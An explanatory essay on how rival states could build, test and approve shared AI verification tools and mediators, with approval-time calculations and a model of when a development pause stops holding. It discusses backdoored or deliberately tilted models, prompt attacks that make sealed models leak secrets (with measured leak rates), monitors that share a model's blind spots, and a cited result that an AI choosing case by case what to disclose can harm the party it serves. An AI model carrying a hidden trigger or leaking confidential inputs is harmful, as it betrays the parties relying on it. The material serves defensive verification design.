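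The proposal also assumes that someone has already checked the model for backdoors and other known flaws, which may be the hardest part for rival states. Open weights would help because each state could test the model at home for as long as it liked, without revealing its methods. But a state could use the same access to find a phrase that tilts the answers in its favour, and keep it secret. Hiding the weights from the public would not solve this, because the most likely attackers are the two states.

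### Sealed hardware and hashes

Duddu and He (2026) built a working version of this idea in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. They ran small open models inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that keeps its contents secret even from the computer's owner. The environment produces signed hashes of the model's weights, each party's input and the final answer. The parties can use these hashes to check that the agreed model ran on the agreed inputs, without seeing one another's data. Duddu and He also trained the models to resist attempts to extract secrets. They used another model to check each answer for leaks, and added a step to rewrite any answer that leaked.

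In the test closest to mediation, the models had to find what several private lists had in common without revealing the items. Hostile prompts made the unprotected models leak private items in 49 to 100 percent of answers. With all the protections, this fell to between 2 and 4 percent. The final check added about 9 seconds to an answer, and rewriting took another 29. Two of the three models did the task about as well as they had without the protections, but the third did noticeably worse.

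A leak rate of 3 percent is high for state secrets, though it might be acceptable for commercial data. If each hostile question had an independent 3 percent chance of working, there would be a 78 percent chance that at least one of 50 questions would work. The real rate could also be higher, because the experiment used the same type of model to block indirect leaks and to judge them, so both might miss the same hints. The experiment also assumed that the owner had already marked every sensitive item, which would be difficult in a long diplomatic document.

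The hashes prove that nobody has swapped the model since the states approved it, but not that the model is trustworthy. Hashing the inputs has the same limit. Before the talks, a state could commit to its secret position by publishing a hash of it, with random text added before hashing so that its rival can't guess the contents. The state couldn't then change the position unnoticed, but the position might have been false from the start.

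Sealed hardware would also again require the states to trust the manufacturer. Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the chip makers, Intel and Nvidia, and leave out attacks that measure a chip's power use or other physical signals. Ansari notes that researchers have repeatedly broken an earlier Intel system of this kind. A state that kept the machine in its own building would have plenty of time to try to break it.

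Cryptography could remove the need to trust the hardware. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that one state could run agreed code on its own secret data and prove that the result is genuine. But current methods can be slow. One system that Duddu and He cite takes about five minutes to produce a single token with a fairly small language model, so a 200-token answer would take about 17 hours. That is too slow for a chatbot, but negotiators in talks that last for months could wait five minutes for a yes or no. Longer inputs and larger models would take more time.

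### What a mediator should disclose

*NDAI Agreements* (2025) uses an economic model to show how AI agents running in sealed hardware could help people who are afraid to share information. In the model, an inventor wants to show an idea to an investor who might steal it. If AI agents examine the idea and settle the payment inside the hardware, the inventor can disclose much more. The agents may make mistakes, but limiting what they can pay or accept preserves most of the benefit. States could similarly limit what an agent may concede.

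*Conditional Recall* (2025) applies similar reasoning to war. Two states might avoid fighting if they could predict who would win, but neither can safely reveal its secret weapons. In a thought experiment, generals inspect each other's bases and take a pill that can make them forget what they saw. People can't forget on demand, but a sealed computer could erase its memory if the talks failed. It would still need reliable evidence about the weapons, because either state could give it false information.

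The states would also have to decide when the AI may disclose what it knows. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that a well-informed AI can make the party it is trying to help worse off. Suppose the AI is trying to help a defending state, knows whether that state is strong or weak, and can tell a possible attacker. If the state is strong, the AI has every reason to say so, because the attacker will then stay away. The attacker can therefore treat silence as a sign of weakness. Without the AI, the attacker would have remained uncertain and might not have attacked.

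The defender can avoid this if the AI commits to silence before it learns anything. The states would therefore need to approve fixed disclosure rules along with the model. An AI that decided case by case what to reveal could do harm even if it tried to help and never leaked a document.

An agent may also have to decide whether its environment is secure enough to share what it knows. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) gives an inventor's AI agent different evidence about the security of its environment and measures how much the agent reveals. For state secrets, a safer system would refuse any input until both governments have checked the hardware themselves.

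### Separate or shared mediators

The amount of joint approval depends mostly on who runs the AI and what it reads:

| Arrangement | What each state approves | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Each state runs its own model | Its own model and network, under national rules | Drafting proposals, studying the text and predicting the other side's reaction |
| Each state runs a copy of the same open model | The shared weights and prompt, and its own hardware | Comparing answers to questions about public documents |
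| Both states send secrets to one system | The model, prompt, hardware, building and disclosure rules | Finding out whether secret positions overlap |

American negotiators could use ChatGPT on a Secret network with only American approval, while Chinese negotiators used DeepSeek under Chinese rules. The two governments would exchange ordinary proposals that their own officials had read, so neither would have to inspect the other's AI. However, they would have little reason to accept how the other side's AI interpreted the treaty.

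Each state could run a copy of the same open model on its own computers as a common reference. Both could ask it the same question about the treaty text and compare hashes of the answers. The hashes would match only if both used the same inputs and software that gives exactly repeatable results. This wouldn't work for secret positions, because each state would need to see the other's input.

Rival states therefore need a shared system only for comparing secrets, the use in which a leak would do the most damage. *LLMs as trusted mediators*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical negotiation in which rival AI companies send encrypted messages to one model. Each company would state how close it is to training a more powerful system, which safety measures it would adopt if enough others did too, and what its conditions are. According to the post, a failed negotiation that leaked these positions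 might be worse than no negotiation.

Someone also has to operate the shared system. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a neutral host, which for two states might be a third country or an international organisation. Both states would then have to vet the host's staff and building, and the host might require its own security approval.

Some of this work could start before the states are ready to share secrets. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere should build tools for verifying AI safety now instead of waiting for political trust. They could begin by testing an AI mediator on an old negotiation whose records both governments have declassified. Both sides would know the real positions, so they could check whether the model correctly identified where those positions overlapped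 and whether it revealed anything else.

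## How long approval by two rival states could take

There seems to be no public record of two rival states approving a shared AI tool. A simple calculation with assumed inputs can still show which parts of the process would take the most time.

### An illustration with assumed inputs

Suppose State A needs 6 months to review a tool and State B needs 9. These assumed figures may be optimistic, since a new company can wait a year or more for a first approval from the Pentagon alone. If State B waits for State A's decision before it starts, approval takes 15 months. If both start on the same day, approval takes 9 months, the time the slower state needs.

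Real reviews vary in length. A simple way to represent this is the exponential distribution, in which an unfinished review has the same chance of ending in the next month however long it has already taken. If the two reviews vary independently in this way and still average 6 and 9 months, the later one finishes after 11.4 months on average. This is the sum of the two averages, 15 months, minus the average wait for the first decision, 3.6 months. State A finishes at a rate of 1/6 per month and State B at 1/9, so their combined rate is 5/18 and the average wait for the first decision is 18/5, or 3.6, months. The result is longer than 9 months because State A sometimes finishes after State B.

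Either state may also reject the design. Suppose each has an independent probability p of demanding a change at the end of each review, and any change sends the tool back to both. Both approve in the same round with probability (1 − p)², so the states need 1/(1 − p)² rounds on average, which is 1.56 if p is 0.2 and 4 if p is 0.5.

| Assumption | State A alone (months) | State B alone (months) | Both states (months) |
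|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reviews, one after the other | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Fixed reviews at the same time | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Variable reviews at the same time | 6 | 9 | 11.4 |
| The same, with a 20% chance that each state objects | 7.5 | 11.3 | 17.8 |
| The same, with a 50% chance that each state objects | 12 | 18 | 45.6 |

Reviewing in parallel saves at most 6 months here, while cutting each state's chance of objecting from 50 to 20 percent saves almost 28. Rival states should therefore care more about avoiding redesigns than about starting on the same day. Some waits are also much longer than the average, since two states that each object half the time have a 32 percent chance of still disagreeing after four rounds.

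### Where the assumptions could fail

Diplomatic disputes may slow both reviews at once. The delays would then overlap, and the average time to get both approvals would fall from 11.4 months towards 9. The two states may also be unable to run their reviews fully in parallel. In warhead inspections, for example, only one side can be the last to examine the device. Any check that must wait for the other state's check adds its full length to the total.

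Restarting both reviews after every change is a pessimistic assumption. If a power meter gets a new casing, for example, nobody needs to review its software again. If every repeat round takes half as long as the first, approval takes about 29 months instead of 46. Each state will probably also learn what the other accepts. If each state's chance of objecting starts at 50 percent and halves after every round, approval takes about 25 months, even if every round is full length.

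Objections may be linked too. If both states always object to the same faults, one redesign satisfies both, and the total falls from 46 months to 23. But the states often want opposite things. The host may ask for a device that stores less data, and the inspector may then object that too little evidence is left to check. Each redesign then makes the next objection more likely, and the process could take longer than 46 months or never end. The calculation also leaves out the time engineers spend on redesigns. If each redesign takes three months, the total in the last row grows by nine months.

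Updates add another delay. If the developer releases a new version every 3 months and the joint review takes 9, the states will be three versions behind when they can first use the tool. If they then review the newest version, their users will be six versions behind by the time that review ends. This assumes that the states treat each version as a new tool, which could be roughly right for a language model but would be wrong for a power meter that stays the same for years.

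The shared arms control devices that rival states accepted took between a few months and eight years. The illustration falls within that range, but the range is too wide to confirm it.

### How long the tools would take to build

The illustration starts with a finished tool, and most verification tools don't exist yet. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart published rough estimates of how long development would take:

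| Tool | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Chip registry, chip counts in data centres, staff interviews, whistleblower programmes | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre | Under 2 years |
| Secure processor added to existing AI chips | 1 to 3 years |
| AI system that reads secrets and reports only a result | 1 to 4 years |
| Tracking a chip's location by signal delay | 2 to 4 years |
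| New AI chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years |
| Data centre that both states trust | Possibly years of joint work |

The researchers Scher and Thiergart think a government that made these tools a priority could have minimal versions of many of them in months and robust ones in a few years. Their estimates assume strong political support.

Ansari expects new chips to take longer. Citing an earlier study, Ansari allows 18 months to 4 years to develop a counter for the operations on each chip, and another 4 years before enough chips have one, for a total of five and a half to eight years. The two estimates differ mainly because Scher and Thiergart think new chips could replace old ones in little more than a year.

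Devices that attach to existing equipment avoid this wait. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration of their data centre gateway in a few months. Some hardware trials have already begun, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* by the engineering firm Amodo. Amodo is building a pilot that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia chips and repeats some of the work to check it. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed where a government-funded team attacks verification tools. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. These descriptions come from the developers themselves, and a working pilot is still far from a device that two intelligence services would accept.

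In August 2026 the American think tank IFP estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification, and called that count optimistic. More staff could therefore speed up development a lot, but they could do little to shorten factory queues or the time a security agency takes to decide.

If a secure add-on processor takes two years to build and the states then need 18 months to approve it, they will wait three and a half years. They could shorten this by letting reviewers follow the design from the start.

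### Adoption by one state

Criminals can use a new AI model without anyone's approval, while a national agency needs approval from its own government, and a tool shared by two states needs approval from both. Harmful uses of AI, and uses by one state alone, may therefore spread faster than shared ones. That would be dangerous if, as Forethought argues, better tools for coordination are close to necessary for a safe transition to more powerful AI.

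If both states must approve the same tool by their usual standards, they can't finish sooner than the slower state would alone. In the illustration's last row, State A could use the tool by itself after a year but could share it with State B only after almost four years.

AI capabilities spread quickly by comparison. IFP estimates that Chinese models and models that anyone can download are about eight months behind the best American ones. It also estimates that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks doubles roughly every five months. If that pace held during an 18-month joint review, attackers' AI would become about twelve times as capable by this measure. A shared tool that was secure against the attacks its designers knew about might no longer be secure by the time the states approved it.

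However, adoption by one state isn't always fast. The National Security Agency reportedly began deploying Anthropic's Mythos within weeks, but ChatGPT reached all Pentagon staff only 440 days after the first report of its contract. The slow American cases took longer than the joint review in the illustration would take if no redesigns were needed. The argument is therefore strongest for criminals and other users who need no approval, and weaker for government agencies.

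One-sided adoption may also make a shared tool harder to agree on. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest that if the United States seemed about to get much more powerful AI than anyone else, its rivals might fear for their survival and think about attacking first, even if the technology could not give America such an advantage. They might react before an American agency adopted the model. Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as a sign of the American state's power, although a private company had built it. A frightened government would probably examine a rival's inspection device more suspiciously, which would raise p in the illustration.

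### When the delay matters less

Rival states may not need complicated tools. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technology, and a state could count chips and install cameras within a year. Interviews and whistleblower programmes also need little preparation.

A more ambitious example is to limit the connections between chips. The states could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. The slow links could still carry users' questions and the model's answers, because text takes up little space. But training a large model across several groups would be hard, because it requires exchanging far more data. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment with visits and cameras, without seeing any code. New training methods that need less communication could weaken this limit.

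Simple tools have drawbacks, though. IFP warns that a reliable agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. Inspectors can easily see that a data centre is off, but the host then loses all the useful work the data centre could have done. Chatham House, a British think tank, writes that China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. Counting chips doesn't require that access, but checking how a developer trained a model might. Simple tools could therefore support a crude limit sooner than a precise one.

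A crisis could also speed up approval. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as threats that led to deep and relatively quick cooperation, even between rivals. According to Chatham House, lasting AI governance may emerge only after a crisis. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, less than ten months after the missile crisis. However, each side watched for violations with its own instruments, so the treaty is evidence that a crisis can speed up an agreement, but not that it can speed up the approval of shared equipment.

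If a crisis cut the average reviews in the illustration from 6 and 9 months to 2 and 3, one round would take 3.8 months. If each state still objected half the time, joint approval would take about 15 months. A crisis would shorten approval much more if it also made the states less demanding, but they would then be accepting risks they had previously considered too high. Faster reviews also don't help if nobody has designed the device yet. Scher and Thiergart warn that there may not be enough time if development starts only after a catastrophe.

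Sometimes an old version is good enough. A chip counter from 2026 will still work in 2029, as long as it can recognise newer chips. An AI mediator that is six versions old could probably still tell whether two negotiating positions overlap. The main risk with any frozen model is that a state finds prompts that make it leak confidential information, and newer models could help with the search. The states could accept an old version's limited abilities, but they would still need a quick way to approve security fixes.

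### How long an agreement can wait

Whether the delay matters depends on how long the states can manage without the tool. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to think about this by modeling a pause in frontier AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the model, both countries do better if they pause than if they race, but each does best if it secretly continues while the other pauses. The agreement works only if each country has time to detect such cheating and restart its own development before the other gains too much.

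The time a cheating follower needs to catch up with the leader shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months. The follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year, and 5.7 months after two years. The countries therefore need more and more monitoring to discourage cheating, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

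In the model, monitoring finds cheating at an average rate of m times a month. If a country has w months to respond, m must be at least ξ/w to make cheating unattractive, where ξ measures the temptation to cheat. Gan gives a country 2.5 points if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if both race, so ξ is ln((3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1)), or about 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's score by 27 points per unit of m. Neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 points it gains from the agreement, so m can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that limit, the countries need at least 6.9 months to respond. After 18.9 months of the pause, the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and the agreement can no longer hold.

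The date is very sensitive to the inputs:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
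| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations, so the 18.9-month figure is not a forecast. The more useful result is that a pause can become unstable even if neither country's AI improves.

Gan does not model accreditation, and monitoring in the model works from the first day. The delay in the table is the time a country needs to restart its own development after it catches the other cheating. The model also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it might reveal, which are the main reason approval takes so long.

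Suppose the states in the example start the pause at once, using simple inspections that are just good enough, and begin a joint review of a better tool the same day. The tool would arrive about a month before the agreement stops holding if the review takes the illustration's 18 months, but more than two years too late if it takes 46. The states couldn't go without monitoring while they waited, because in the model each country would then do better by cheating.

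An early agreement would avoid much of this problem. Gan applies the model to a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 but don't pause frontier development until 2035. Six years would be enough even for the 46-month approval, and perhaps for building the tool first. But the planned pause lasts five years, much longer than 18.9 months, so the states would need cheaper or better monitoring during it. Even in the basic example, they need about 70 percent more monitoring at month 18 than at the start. If this requires new equipment, they should start approving it before the pause begins.

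### What the states could do before an agreement

Publishing designs is the easiest step, because one side can do it alone. If an American laboratory publishes a network tap's circuits and software, Chinese experts can look for faults at home without admitting that their government is interested. The designers can then fix many problems before a formal review begins. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a US Department of Energy national laboratory run a project to develop verification methods, possibly with similar projects abroad. These laboratories have experience building shared devices for warhead inspections.

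IFP suggests the US government lead a consortium with AI companies to build the tools. It acknowledges that other governments might then trust the tools less, but thinks a quick start is probably more important than foreign support. The illustration gives some reason to doubt this. If American leadership raised the other state's chance of objecting from 20 to 50 percent and changed nothing else, joint approval would take about 28 months instead of 18. The quick start would have to save more than ten months to be worthwhile. Letting foreign experts observe the work might be a good compromise.

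Before they agree on a treaty, the states could also agree on how to test a tool. Ansari recommends asking for tamper-evident equipment, which shows when someone has interfered with it, instead of equipment that nobody can break into. Nuclear inspectors already use this standard, and it would give reviewers a realistic point at which to stop. Otherwise, a state could always name one more attack that the device might not withstand. The two governments could also agree in advance on how much secret information a device may leak and how often it may raise a false alarm.

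IFP proposes a competition that could help them choose these limits. Each team would run real AI work on a small cluster and make mock agreements with the others, such as agreeing to answer users' questions but not train new models. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught or for proving that another team had broken one. IFP accepts that no competition could match a real attack by a major intelligence service. The competition could still expose weak designs before governments spent months reviewing them. IFP also wants the United States and China to discuss which tools they would use, and whether they would check each other or rely on a third party.

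Parallel review needs more cooperation, because both governments have to commit staff and give them the same documents. They could start with a harmless trial, such as a power meter in a civilian data centre that both are willing to show. Reviewers would learn each other's requirements without either state having to expose a military secret. Reviewers should report serious objections as soon as they find them. If State A finds a fatal fault in its second month and doesn't report it, State B would waste seven more months on a design that has to change.

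For an AI model, the states' most valuable step would be to agree on an update process. They could decide in advance which changes need a full review, which need only a fixed set of tests and who may reject an update. If a small change took one month to approve and new versions came out every three months, users would never be more than one version behind. Each state could also run its own secret tests on every version. Skipping the full review would be safer for the software around a model than for the model itself, because retraining could introduce a hidden fault that no fixed set of tests would find. The states should therefore keep the last approved version available and give either side the right to return to it.

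Some decisions have to wait for the agreement. The host can't certify a device for a building that negotiators haven't chosen, and the inspector can't pick a random copy before a factory has made any. Designers also need to know which rule a tool will check, as Luke argued in the case of information barriers. Scher and Thiergart favour secure add-on processors partly because the states could decide later what the processors should check. But flexible equipment gives reviewers more possible uses to worry about, so it might take longer to approve than a device with one fixed task.

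Technical preparation also can't make a government agree to inspections. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop verification before any technical limit does. A state that has already tested a published design can decide faster once it wants an agreement, but until then its officials can keep delaying approval by requesting more redesigns.
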